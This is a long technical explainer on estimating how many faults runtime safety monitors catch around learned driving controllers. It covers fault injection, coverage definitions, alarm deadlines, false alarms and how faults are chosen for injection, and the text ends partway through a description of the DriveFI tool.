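# Measuring how many faults runtime monitors catch around machine-learning controllers

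## Runtime monitors, learned controllers and what coverage means

A runtime monitor observes a system while it operates and raises an alarm, or takes control, when a required condition is no longer met. Engineers add one when they cannot trust the controller, the component that decides what the system does, to be safe on its own. In a nuclear plant, for example, a reactor protection system measures coolant flow, pressure and temperature and shuts the reactor down when the readings go outside their limits. The monitor's coverage is the fraction of faults or hazards that it catches. To estimate it, engineers usually cause many faults deliberately and count how many the monitor catches.

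Monitors matter more for learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training rather than explicit programming. Nobody writes a full specification for such a controller, so its behaviour cannot be checked against one. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, adds that the conditions a model meets in service drift away from its training data, and that testing before release cannot include every scenario.

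In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) had a single neural network drive a simulated car around a virtual town, turning sensor data directly into driving commands. They added a much simpler monitor, which uses no machine learning and reads a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). The monitor compares two consecutive scans to track the objects ahead, estimates how fast the car is closing on them, and triggers emergency braking when the car no longer has enough distance to stop safely. Judging whether the car is about to hit something is much easier than driving through traffic, so engineers can hope to keep the monitor small enough to verify. The lidar is also separate from the network's own sensors, so a defect in those does not affect the monitor.

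### What each kind of monitor can observe

The lidar brake is a safety-envelope monitor. It compares the physical state of the car with a boundary inside which the car can still reach safety. It responds the same way whether a software bug, a corrupted memory chip or a misjudgement by the network brought the car near that boundary. It is limited by its sensor and by the model of the world used to set the boundary. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that a laser cannot tell a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow a little. A monitor that stops for both is too conservative to be much use on a road.

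A mathematical proof can back such an envelope, but only within the model that the proof assumes. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* that a car with a neural controller never collides on a motorway, however long the trip and even when reaction time and braking force vary. Their model has a single lane with cars ahead or behind, so the theorem does not cover a car that cuts in from the next lane.

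A watchdog is far cruder and triggers only when an expected signal does not arrive in time. If the driving network hangs or its computer crashes, the steering commands stop and the watchdog triggers. It has no access to the content of the commands, so it cannot detect a network that sends dangerous steering commands on time.

An output checker tests the content of the controller's output against limits, rules or a second computation. For example, it can check that a steering angle is one the car can physically take, or that the angle doesn't jump by more than a few degrees between two commands. Ferreira and colleagues describe a check on object detectors that looks for flickering, since a real object does not vanish and reappear in successive video frames. Output checkers miss wrong outputs that look plausible. The network's own confidence score does not reliably catch these, because neural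 networks can assign high confidence to wrong outputs. Engineers can also check values inside the network. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) describes a method that pulls back any value that exceeds a set bound, but leaves corrupted values under the bound unchanged. Those missed values matter more in a steering network, which has to output the right number, than in an image classifier, which only has to rank the right label first.

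Input detectors, usually out-of-distribution detectors, compare incoming data with the training data and flag what looks unfamiliar, such as fog, a camera defect or water drops on the lens. Engineers often use a shift in the data as a proxy for a drop in performance because, as Naveed and colleagues note, the correct answer is rarely available while the system runs. But Ferreira and colleagues stress that unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous and familiar ones are not always safe. A network may drive well through its first snowfall, where the detector would raise a false alarm, and then misread an ordinary sunny street, where the detector would miss the failure.

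### From a flipped bit to a wrong steering command

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems* (2012), which University of Virginia engineers wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the wrong internal state that results, and a failure as wrong service that others can observe at the system's boundary. A fault is dormant until some computation activates it. When one component fails, its failure becomes a fault for the next component.

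*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the whole chain in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Openpilot's neural network predicts the lane, the vehicles ahead and the car's own path. The network's weights, the numbers set during training, are stored in ordinary main memory, where cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip bits. Standard error-correcting memory repairs a single flipped bit, so Zhao and colleagues studied pairs of flipped bits.

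The fault here is a flipped bit in a stored weight, and how much harm it can do depends heavily on which bit flips. Computers commonly store a weight as a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, much like scientific notation in base two. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) shows that a flip in the mantissa causes a bounded change, while a flip in exponent bit j multiplies or divides the weight by 2 to the power 2^j. For example, in the usual 32-bit format, flipping the top mantissa bit changes a weight of 0.5 to 0.75, while flipping the top exponent bit changes it to roughly 1.7 × 10^38.

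When the network next multiplies by that weight, the fault becomes active, and the wrong intermediate values are the error. The last layers of openpilot's network compute physical quantities such as distance by simple linear steps, which do not mask distortions from earlier layers. The predicted path bends to one side, the planner follows it, and the controller fails by sending a wrong steering command to the car. Since the weight stays wrong in memory, the same thing happens in the following frames.

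Of the monitors above, the watchdog would not trigger here because commands still arrive on time, and the input detector would not trigger because the camera image is normal. An output checker would catch a sudden swerve but probably miss a gentle drift. The lidar brake would react only if the drift brought an obstacle within stopping distance, so crossing a lane marking would not be enough to trigger it. Engineers say there is a demand on the monitor when the controller has put the car in a hazardous situation that the monitor has to resolve.

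Most flipped bits do not cause a hazard. Zhao and colleagues simulated drives of 60 seconds each. When they flipped two bits at random, the car came dangerously close to the vehicle ahead in 0.5% of drives and left its lane in 1%. With no fault, the figures were 0% and 1%. A fault-free run used as the reference for judging runs with faults is called a golden run. Without golden runs, engineers would have blamed the lane departures on the flipped bits. When the researchers searched for the most damaging bits and flipped them at the most dangerous moments, the car came dangerously close to the vehicle ahead in 42.25% of drives and left its lane in 76%.

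Fault injection means introducing faults on purpose and recording what happens. Its main attraction is that it exercises the code for detecting and handling faults, which almost never runs in normal service. Such code made up as much as 40 to 50 percent of the executable code in the two reactor-protection platforms that the Virginia engineers tested.

### Mistakes with no defect behind them

A learned controller can go wrong even when every bit in memory is correct and every line of code does what its programmer intended, whereas the chain from fault to failure assumes that something broke. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and the car industry, traces this to the learning process. The designers choose a family of functions that the network can represent, and even the best of these may differ from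 the ideal function, which would map every scene to the right response (approximation error). The training data are only a sample of the world, so the function that fits them best may not be the best in the family (estimation error). The training procedure searches step by step and can get stuck, so it may settle on a worse function still (optimisation error).

"Error" here has its machine-learning sense, a distance between two functions, which Delseny and colleagues distinguish from the dependability-engineering sense, a wrong internal state. The trigger for a machine-learning error is an ordinary input, such as a particular pedestrian in a particular light, so flipping bits will not reproduce it. Yet it puts the same demand on the lidar brake as a corrupted weight would. A coverage figure based only on flipped bits leaves out these demands, which may well be the majority for a learned controller.

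### Coverage as a conditional probability

Coverage always has a "given that" in it. Detection coverage is the probability that the monitor signals in time, given that an activated fault is present. Mitigation coverage is the probability that the monitor prevents the accident, given a hazard that would otherwise cause one. A range check that flags an absurd weight before the car has moved an inch adds to detection coverage. Whether the car then stops short of the lorry is a matter of mitigation coverage, and a monitor can fail there in two ways: it may not notice the obstacle, or it may notice, brake and hit it anyway. (Code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests executes, is a different quantity and says nothing about how many faults a monitor catches.)

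The condition "would otherwise cause an accident" is hard to check, because once the monitor has braked, nobody can see whether an accident would have happened. Terrosi and colleagues avoided this problem by using simulation. They first let the network drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived, recorded everything, and then replayed the same drive with the monitor switched on. They defined mitigation coverage as the number of crashes the monitor prevented divided by the number the network caused without it.

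People want this number because of a short piece of arithmetic:

accident rate = rate of demands × (1 − mitigation coverage)

If the controller creates 1 demand per 1,000 hours and the monitor handles 99% of them, 1 demand in 100 causes an accident, which gives 1 accident per 100,000 hours. The same calculation applies to the simulated car. In normal traffic, its least-trained network caused 0.95 crashes per kilometre and the monitor prevented 76% of them, leaving about 0.23 per kilometre (0.95 × 0.24).

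The formula reduces the amount of testing needed to estimate the accident rate. At the rates in the first example, collecting twenty accidents would take around two million hours of driving, while collecting twenty demands would take 20,000. Engineers can stage as many demands as they like in a simulator to measure coverage. The accident rate depends on the small share of demands that the monitor misses, so a drop in coverage from 99% to 98% doubles the number of accidents. Both factors need to come from the same controller, because coverage depends on the mix of demands that a controller produces, and a figure from one controller may be wrong for another.

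### Sound and complete monitors

An ideal monitor is complete, meaning it raises an alarm at every violation of the condition it checks, and sound, meaning it never raises an alarm without a violation. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a monitor that always raises an alarm is complete and one that never does is sound. Achieving both is difficult, and real monitors fall short for several reasons.

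One difficulty is noise, since a handful of lidar points may be a child's leg, a bump in the road surface, or nothing. *Safe Perception* (2022), which proposes a lidar monitor for a car's main perception system, observes that earlier designs wrongly assumed such stray points were easy to filter out. A stricter filter reduces false alarms but also tends to miss more real obstacles.

The condition may also be too weak. A checker that accepts any steering angle under ten degrees can enforce its rule perfectly and still allow a five-degree error towards oncoming traffic. The NRC methodology describes monitors as only weakly complete if they reject some erroneous runs but accept others, and it identifies this as the source of imperfect coverage. When a monitor misses an injected fault, the miss shows a gap in what the monitor checks.

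An alarm must also come early enough to be useful. Terrosi and colleagues gave their monitor the last two seconds before each crash to raise an alarm. In that time, a car at their top speed of 50 km/h covers about 28 metres. An alarm half a second before the crash would be correct but too late to help.

A false alarm is an alert raised when the monitor doesn't need to intervene. The simulated car in the example above had a false-alarm rate of around 0.5%. At ten simulation steps per second, that is one false alert for every 20 seconds of safe driving, if each step counts separately. False alarms can cause accidents, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. Terrosi and colleagues left such accidents out of their simulation, and the accident-rate formula leaves them out too, so applying it to a real vehicle requires another term for the harm the monitor causes.

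Engineers who want to use a coverage figure in that formula therefore have three practical questions to settle. The first is how to estimate the fraction, and how far to trust the estimate, when they can inject only a tiny share of all possible faults. The second is whether a figure measured on one software configuration (one exact combination of source code, compiler settings, libraries, parameters and model weights) applies to another. The third is what changes when the controller is learned, since the same fault may then have different outcomes from one run to the next, and each round of training may change the set of demands on the monitor.

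## Deciding what counts as a fault, a detection and a miss

Before injecting any faults, engineers have to define what they will inject, how early an alarm must come to count as a detection, and which runs belong in the denominator when they calculate coverage. The same results can give 32% or 98.5% coverage, depending on these definitions.

### Writing down the experiment

The usual template is the FARM model, which Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) applied to a computer network called Delta-4 in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*. FARM stands for faults, activations, readouts and measures. Engineers inject the faults. The activations are the inputs and workload the system handles during a run, which determine whether a dormant fault becomes active. The readouts are what the engineers record, and the measures are the figures they calculate from the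 readouts, such as coverage or mean time to detection.

Delta-4 had four computers on a local network, each with a network controller designed to disconnect itself if it malfunctioned. The researchers injected faults into one controller by forcing the pins of its chips to 0 or 1 while the computers exchanged messages. They recorded whether the faulty controller disconnected itself (detection) and whether the other computers kept communicating correctly (tolerance). They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each.

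For each experiment, the NRC methodology specifies the system's inputs and the fault's type, location, value, start time and duration. "A flipped bit in the steering network" is therefore too vague, because another team repeating the experiment would need to know which bit of which weight flipped, during which drive and when, and whether it stayed flipped.

The model also fits learned components that have no defect. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) used normal images as the activations and altered ones, for example with added fog or noise, as the faults. They scored every alarm on whether the image was altered and on whether the classifier was wrong. If the monitor flags a foggy road sign that the classifier still reads correctly, the alarm is right about the fog but wrong about the classifier, because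 it cancels a correct answer. The same monitor's coverage can therefore be quite different for altered images and for wrong answers.

### The possible outcomes of a run

An injected fault may never become an error, for instance because the program overwrites the corrupted memory before reading it. About 7% of the Delta-4 faults never became errors. Arlat and colleagues left these runs out when they calculated coverage per error, since the monitor had no error to detect. However, a monitor that regularly checks the stored weights against a checksum can find a flipped bit before the network uses it. That alarm is neither a detected error nor a false alarm, so engineers should count it separately.

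Whether a fault counts as having become an error depends on where the engineers measure. Delta-4 had current sensors at the injection points. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, injected sensor faults into openpilot and compared its gas, brake and steering commands with those of a fault-free "golden" run. They counted any difference as an activated fault, so a wrong value that the software absorbs before it reaches the commands counts as no effect. A probe inside the software would record the same value as an error. The same monitor's coverage per error therefore changes with the rule.

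When an error occurs, the intended outcome is that the monitor detects it and the system tolerates it. The monitor may also detect the error without preventing a failure, as when the lidar brake triggers and the car still hits the obstacle. Such a run counts towards detection coverage but against mitigation coverage. If the monitor does not detect the error and the system fails, the run is a miss. When the system produces a wrong output with no crash or alarm, engineers call it silent data corruption.

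An undetected error can also be harmless, perhaps because the next camera frame replaces the corrupted value. Such an error is hard to tell apart from a latent one, which is still in the system when the run ends and may cause a failure later. Arlat and colleagues suggest a pessimistic calculation that treats runs with either kind of error as possible failures. This caution is justified for latent errors because one may surface at the same time as a second fault, and the system may not be able to handle both.

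In the best version of Delta-4, the network failed to tolerate 18 of 4,019 errors, which gives a coverage of 99.55%. An earlier version with less self-checking hardware had a coverage of 85%.

For a vehicle, engineers also need to know which errors lead to a hazard. Rubaiyat and colleagues wrote separate checks for three hazards: getting too close to the vehicle ahead, stopping with no vehicle ahead, and leaving the lane. Faults injected with guidance from a hazard analysis were more likely to lead to a hazard than faults injected at random. The hazard checks need to be independent of the monitor under test. Otherwise, a hazard that the monitor cannot detect would also be left out of the denominator of the detection rate.

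### How long to wait for an alarm

Statisticians call the time at which a run is stopped the censoring time. If the monitor has raised no alarm by then, it is unknown whether it would have raised one later. Arlat and colleagues therefore treat coverage as a function of time, C(t), the share of runs in which the monitor has raised an alarm within a time t of the fault. C(t) cannot fall as t increases, so stopping early tends to give too low an estimate of the final coverage. It also makes the monitor look faster than it is, because the mean detection time leaves out the slowest detections.

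Suppose braking can save the car only if the alarm comes within 0.8 seconds of an error. If a monitor detects 65 of 100 errors within 0.4 seconds, 80 within 0.8 seconds and 88 within ten seconds, the correct detection rate is 80%. Engineers who stop the runs at 0.4 seconds will report 65%, because they count as misses 15 errors that the monitor would have detected in time. Those who wait ten seconds and count every alarm will report 88%, although eight of the alarms came too late to help.

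Engineers therefore need to set both a deadline for an alarm to count and an observation window, after which the run ends. The window should be much longer than the deadline so that slow hazards have time to develop. A car that drifts out of its lane after 20 seconds looks safe in a 10-second run. If the monitor also missed the drift, the short window leaves that miss out of the hazard count and inflates coverage. The NRC methodology bases the window on the monitor's speed and the dynamics of the controlled system, and suggests trial runs to adjust it.

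### Deriving the deadline from physics

Car-safety engineers call the available time the fault tolerant time interval. The standard ISO 26262 defines it as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, as cited in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024). The monitor has to detect the fault and react within that time. The chip maker Microchip's glossary, *Abbreviations and Definitions*, includes a time limit in its definition of a detected fault. But ISO 26262 gives very little guidance on how to work out the interval, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019).

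For braking, school mechanics is enough. A car at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Suppose a fault occurs when a stationary obstacle is a distance x ahead, and the brakes take a time d to respond to an alarm. If the car holds its speed until then, the latest useful alarm comes this long after the fault:

deadline = (x − v²/(2a)) / v − d

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car needs 16.1 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s². With the obstacle 30 metres away, it has 13.9 metres to spare, which it covers in one second. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the monitor has 0.8 seconds to raise the alarm.

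However, a faulty controller may not hold a constant speed. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for a car's perception system, considers a car braking behind a stopped vehicle. The braking cuts out when the car is 19.65 metres away and travelling at 11.11 m/s (40 km/h). In the worst case, the car accelerates at 3.02 m/s² during the interruption, and a crash becomes unavoidable after 0.48 seconds. At constant speed, this would take almost 0.8 seconds.

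Where no simple formula exists, engineers can find the deadline by injecting faults. In *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*, Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues (2017) simulated a car 1.19 metres wide in a 2.5-metre lane, leaving 0.655 metres on each side. They injected faults of different durations and checked whether the car strayed further than that or the steering reached its limit. The car could tolerate a permanent failure of its satellite positioning for 177 milliseconds. They also report limits of more than 600 milliseconds for other faults, so a single deadline would be too strict for some faults or too lenient for others.

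Jones and colleagues note that engineers record the time of a fault exactly but judge the onset of the hazard subjectively. They propose scoring the hazard from 0 to 100, based on distances, speeds and road conditions, and using a threshold to mark its onset. This makes the measurement repeatable, though someone still has to choose the threshold.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the deadline for detection matters. In its simulation, an obstacle stood at the outer edge of a car's path through a bend, and the experiment compared different ways of marking out the area that a lidar monitor should watch. When the area was a parallelogram, the monitor detected the obstacle too late to avoid a collision. When the area followed the curve of the planned path, the monitor detected the obstacle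 in every trial and prevented every collision.

### One set of results, four percentages

Suppose engineers inject 10,000 faults, of which 4,000 become errors, and the monitor catches 3,200 of those errors before the deadline. When they repeat the runs with the monitor switched off, 1,000 of the 4,000 errors cause a hazard. The monitor had caught 850 of those 1,000 in time and missed 150.

| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
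|---|---|---|
| 32% | 3,200 / 10,000 | How often does an injected fault lead to a timely detection? |
| 80% | 3,200 / 4,000 | How often does the monitor catch an error in time? |
| 85% | 850 / 1,000 | How often does it catch an error that would cause a hazard? |
| 98.5% | (10,000 − 150) / 10,000 | How often does an injected fault cause no uncaught hazard? |

The 80% is the detection coverage, which is useful for questions such as whether the monitor will find damaged hardware. The 85% is the right starting point for an accident rate, because the 80% is calculated over all 4,000 errors, 3,000 of which were harmless. But the 85% equals the mitigation coverage only if the response works every time. If the car brakes on time in 850 runs but avoids the accident in only 820, the mitigation coverage is 82%.

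The 85% also depends on the assumption that the other 650 undetected errors, which had caused no hazard when the runs ended, were harmless. If all of them would have caused a hazard later, the monitor would have caught only 850 of 1,650, or 52%.

The 32% figure helps engineers plan how many faults to inject, but it is a poor measure of how well the monitor works. Even a perfect monitor would score only 40%, because the other 6,000 faults had no effect.

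The 98.5% makes the monitor look more effective than it is. The score would be 90% even without a monitor, since 9,000 of the 10,000 faults would cause no hazard. Injecting another 10,000 faults into unused memory would raise the 98.5% to 99.25% and halve the 32%, but leave the 80% and 85% unchanged. For the same reason, the 32% and the 98.5% are poor figures for comparing program versions.

The 98.5% describes the controller and monitor together, so engineers can combine it with the rate at which such faults occur. They have to get that rate from elsewhere, such as field data, because injection shows only what happens once a fault is present. Combining the 98.5% with the rate of demands is a mistake. At one demand per 1,000 hours, a coverage of 85% gives one accident in about 6,700 hours. Using 98.5% in the same formula gives one in about 67,000 hours, which is ten times too optimistic.

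A monitor can look more or less effective depending on whether the denominator is mistakes or accidents. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian stepped out in front of a car while the researchers disturbed its camera images. The monitor caught about three quarters of the images in which the pedestrian detector made a mistake, but prevented only half of the accidents.

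### False alarms

Coverage does not penalise false alarms. A monitor whose alarm is always on catches all 4,000 errors and all 1,000 hazards, so it scores 100% on both, and the car never moves. Engineers should therefore run the monitor with the same settings on fault-free runs, and report how often it raises an alarm there beside the coverage figure. (Some alarms in the faulty runs would have occurred anyway, and those need a correction of their own.)

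Some real monitors behave almost like the always-on alarm. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested monitors for a network that locates the runway in images taken during landing (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026). When they added mild noise to the images, the network was wrong on 32% of them. A monitor that checks brightness and similar properties caught all these errors, but it also rejected nearly all the images the network had got right. On several sets of altered images in Ferreira and colleagues' benchmark of image classifiers, one monitor flagged all the altered images and all the normal ones.

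The unit matters for false alarms too. In the pedestrian simulations, Guerin and colleagues found that the monitor raised needless alarms on only 6.5% of images but cut the car's driving time by 80%. Part of that loss comes from their assumption that the car never restarts after an emergency stop. A rate per hour or per kilometre, together with the effect of each alarm on the vehicle, is more informative than a percentage of images.

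*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports fault-free results as a baseline, which is good practice. The emergency brake triggered in 6.1% of the 720 fault-free runs, only for genuine hazards. It is hard to see why the brake triggered at all, though, because its threshold was 1.2 seconds to collision and the shortest time to collision in any of the runs was 1.6 seconds.

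### A template for a coverage claim

A usable claim fits in one paragraph. The numbers below are illustrative, and engineers would replace everything in italics with their own details.

> The team injected *10,000* faults of *these types, selected in this way*, into *this software configuration* under *these driving conditions*. According to *this comparison with golden runs*, *4,000* of the faults became errors, and *1,000* of those errors caused *this hazard* when the monitor was off. In *850* of those *1,000* cases, the monitor raised an alarm within *0.8 seconds* of the fault, a deadline derived from *this calculation*. Its detection coverage for hazardous errors is therefore *85%*, with a margin of error of about *2 percentage points*. The monitor's response prevented the accident in *820* cases. When each *60-second* run ended, *650* undetected errors had caused no hazard. In *500 hours*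 of fault-free driving under the same conditions and settings, the monitor raised *three* false alarms, which caused *these effects*.

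## Choosing which faults to inject

The claim template has blanks for the types of fault engineers injected and how they selected them. Both choices affect the result. For instance, without changing the monitor, a team can raise the measured coverage of a range check by adding faults that produce values far outside the allowed range.

### Faults along the controller's stack

In a self-driving car, data flow from the sensors to a perception network, then to a planner, and finally to the steering, throttle and brakes. Faults can enter at any point.

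| Fault class | How engineers imitate it | Monitor that should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flips in memory, registers or weights | Flip bits in a stored value or in the result of an instruction | Checksum on stored weights; range check inside the network; watchdog if the program crashes or hangs |
| Programming mistakes | Make small changes to the source code | Output checker; safety-envelope monitor |
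| Corrupted data between components | Overwrite the data that one component passes to the next | Output checker at that interface |
| Late, lost or frozen messages | Delay, drop or repeat messages | Watchdog for late and lost messages; timestamp check for repeated ones |
| Degraded sensors | Add noise, black out part of an image, or hold a reading at one value | Input detector; comparison with a second sensor |
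| False or missing objects | Add, delete or move entries in the list of perceived objects | Safety-envelope monitor with its own sensor for missing objects; comparison with a second sensor for false ones |
| Wrong high-level commands | Replace the planner's decision, for example "slow down" with "speed up" | Output checker; safety-envelope monitor |

Bit flips are easy to inject, but a brief one seldom affects the car. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues flipped bits in the results of instructions while NVIDIA's driving software controlled a simulated car. In 7.35% of 2,400 runs, the software crashed or hung, which a watchdog should detect. In another 1.9%, the commands to the car changed silently. The car stayed safe in every run because the software keeps recalculating its commands from fresh sensor data and smooths them. A flipped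 bit in a stored weight is more dangerous because it persists.

A watchdog can miss frozen messages because they arrive on time with old content. Checking timestamps catches a buffer that keeps resending the same message, but not a speed sensor that is stuck at one reading and stamps each message with the current time. Engineers need a second source of speed data to catch the stuck sensor.

Where engineers inject a fault also determines which monitors can detect it. If they delete a pedestrian from the list of perceived objects, the camera image stays normal, so an input detector that watches the image has nothing unusual to detect, and it would be unfair to count this as a miss. Engineers should inject faults upstream of the monitor they are testing and include some that affect the monitor's own sensor or computer.

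Many different defects can lead to the same perception error. For example, a dirty lens, a corrupted weight or an ordinary mistake by the network can each make the system miss a pedestrian. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) therefore inject the errors themselves, which they call hallucinations, into the data that perception passes to control, regardless of cause. They ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights and injected hallucinations in 9,661 of them. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, late data and angular drift each significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought the cars closer to other vehicles, but the rise in collisions was not statistically significant.

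Injecting the symptoms of perception errors saves engineers from modelling every sensor, and it can produce phantom objects. Some earlier models of perception errors start from the objects actually in the simulated scene, so they can delete or move a car but cannot add one that isn't there. The collision results rank the symptoms by how dangerous they are at one kind of junction, not by how often a real perception system produces them.

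### How closely injected errors resemble real bugs

Nobody knows which bugs remain in released software, so engineers imitate them by mutation, which means making a small change to the source code and running the changed program. The changes should resemble bugs that survive testing. *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors* (Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues, 2014) used 12 types of change based on bugs found in deployed software, such as removing a function call, removing a condition or passing the wrong variable to a function. The study's tool makes each change only where a programmer could plausibly have made that mistake. For example, it removes an "if" only when the "if" encloses at most five statements, because programmers are unlikely to forget one around a larger block.

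Mutation wastes a lot of runs. In 61.8% of Lanzaro and colleagues' experiments, the program executed the mutated code with no visible effect. Many engineers therefore corrupt the data at the component's interface instead of mutating its code, for instance by flipping a bit or returning an error code. Every injection then produces an error, and engineers don't need the source code. But this works as a substitute only if the corrupted data look like what a real bug would produce.

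Lanzaro and colleagues checked this with 2,957 mutations in three widely used libraries: a database, an XML parser and a file compressor. They recorded everything each library wrote to memory that the calling program could read, and compared it with a fault-free run. Of the mutations that changed this data, 50 to 60% corrupted more than eight bytes, the largest value that one instruction could handle on their computer. The median was between 50 and 110 bytes, depending on the library, whereas a single bit flip corrupts one byte. Corrupted memory accompanied 75.2% of wrong return values, so tools that inject only an error code leave out much of the damage.

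A larger study by Natella, Winter and colleagues (2018), *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, used 10,287 mutations in ten programs, including a path-finder and a video compressor. The mutations corrupted interface data in 31.8% of all runs and 55.6% of runs with a visible effect. In 45.8% of the runs where the component corrupted data, signalled an error, or did both, it corrupted data without signalling an error.

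Most of the wrong values were close to the correct value or were special values such as 0. Few matched the one or two flipped bits that many injection tools use, but this is partly because of how the researchers sorted the values. When a value fitted both patterns, they counted it as an offset from the correct value rather than as a bit flip. Flipping any one of the lowest ten bits of a whole number changes it by at most 512, so the result would count as an offset. The sorting does not affect the findings on silence or on the amount of corrupted data.

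A monitor's coverage can depend heavily on whether the injected faults are bit flips or realistic errors. For example, a program might store the distance to the car ahead as a 32-bit whole number of centimetres, with a checker that rejects negative distances and anything over 200 metres. Flipping any of the top 17 bits gives a value that the checker rejects, so it catches at least 53% of random flips. But if the car is 30 metres ahead and a bug adds ten metres to the distance, the checker always accepts the result.

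How much data to corrupt depends on the interface. In two game-playing programs, most bugs corrupted very little data because the component returned its decision as a pair of numbers. A steering command is similarly small, so corrupting one value is reasonable. A list of perceived objects is more like the larger structures in the study, where a bug usually removed elements or altered them, but not both. Natella and colleagues also advise repeating the injection when a program calls the component in a loop, as driving software does for every frame.

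Both studies used mutations instead of real bugs, and the programs were ordinary software without neural networks. Lanzaro and colleagues cite several studies to support mutation, but one of them compared only 12 real faults with 24 mutations in a small program. A team with records of its own past bugs should check whether its injected errors resemble them.

A wasted run takes longer in driving software because each run is a simulated drive. Jha and colleagues needed nine minutes per drive with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. At that speed, 1,000 mutations take 150 hours, and if 61.8% have no effect, about 93 of those hours are wasted. Engineers can first replay recorded sensor data through each mutated version and simulate only the versions whose commands differ from the golden run. They should count the mutations they drop, since some may have an effect in situations missing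 from the recording.

A network learns its weights in training, so editing source code does not imitate a badly trained network. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) mentions a framework that mutates the model itself, for example by removing a neuron or shuffling data.

### One flipped bit or several

A single particle strike can corrupt several bits, so campaigns that flip one bit at a time might understate the damage. Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson (2020), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Single and Multiple Bit-Flip Errors*, compared how often single and multiple flips caused silent data corruption, using 27 million experiments on 15 programs with up to 30 flips per run. Multiple flips raised the rate by more than five percentage points in only about 2% of the multiple-bit campaigns, because extra flips tend to crash the program instead of silently corrupting its output.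 When multiple flips did raise the rate, two or three were usually enough to reach the maximum.

Single flips were a worse stand-in when the researchers corrupted results as the program wrote them than when they corrupted values it was about to read. For written results, single flips understated silent corruption in about half of the programs, by up to 17 percentage points. The gap was largest in a program that did mathematical calculations and seldom crashed after a flip.

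A neural network may behave more like that program than like the others. Chen and colleagues point out that faults in a network change its numbers but rarely its execution path, so extra flips have fewer ways to cause a crash. They still used only single flips, citing earlier evidence that multiple flips have similar effects. Engineers can check this by repeating only part of a campaign with two and three flips. For weights in error-correcting memory, engineers need to inject combinations of flips that the memory cannot repair.

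### Random sampling and guided search

Engineers inject faults for two purposes. To estimate coverage, they draw faults at random from a defined fault space, weighted by how often each occurs in service, so that the sample represents the faults they did not try. To find the monitor's weaknesses, they search for the faults it is most likely to miss.

BinFI, Chen and colleagues' tool, illustrates the difference. It looks for critical bits, which change a network's output enough to matter when flipped, for instance by turning the steering more than 60 degrees from the correct angle. Most operations in a network are monotonic, meaning that a larger change in the input changes the output at least as much as a smaller one does. If flipping a middle bit of a number is harmless, flipping a less significant bit should be harmless too, so BinFI tests a more significant one next. If flipping the middle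 bit does matter, BinFI tests a less significant one. By halving the range each time, it finds the boundary between harmless and critical bits in about six trials per 32-bit number.

BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits with about a fifth of the trials that flipping every bit would take. Random injection with the same number of trials found about 19%. But random injection needed fewer trials to estimate the overall share of critical bits. In NVIDIA's Dave steering network, 40.9% of the bits were critical at the 60-degree threshold. With a quarter of BinFI's trials, random injection came within 0.25 percentage points of the true share, but it found only about 5% of the critical bits.

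The shortcut is less reliable when a network contains non-monotonic operations. In an image classifier with one such operation, almost a quarter of the bits that BinFI marked as critical were harmless.

In a moving car, the danger of a fault also depends on when it occurs. DriveFI, the tool that Jha and colleagues built, selects both the fault and the moment:

1. It records a fault-free drive and calculates a safety margin for every camera frame. The margin is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs to stop.
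2. It uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different quantities depend on each other, to predict the car's motion if one variable took a wrong value in that frame. The links in the model follow the flow of data through the driving software. The researchers fitted it to drives with and without random faults.
3. It recalculates the margin from the predicted motion. If the margin was positive before and is now zero or negative, the fault goes on a list.
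4. It injects each fault on the list in the simulator to see whether a hazard really follows.

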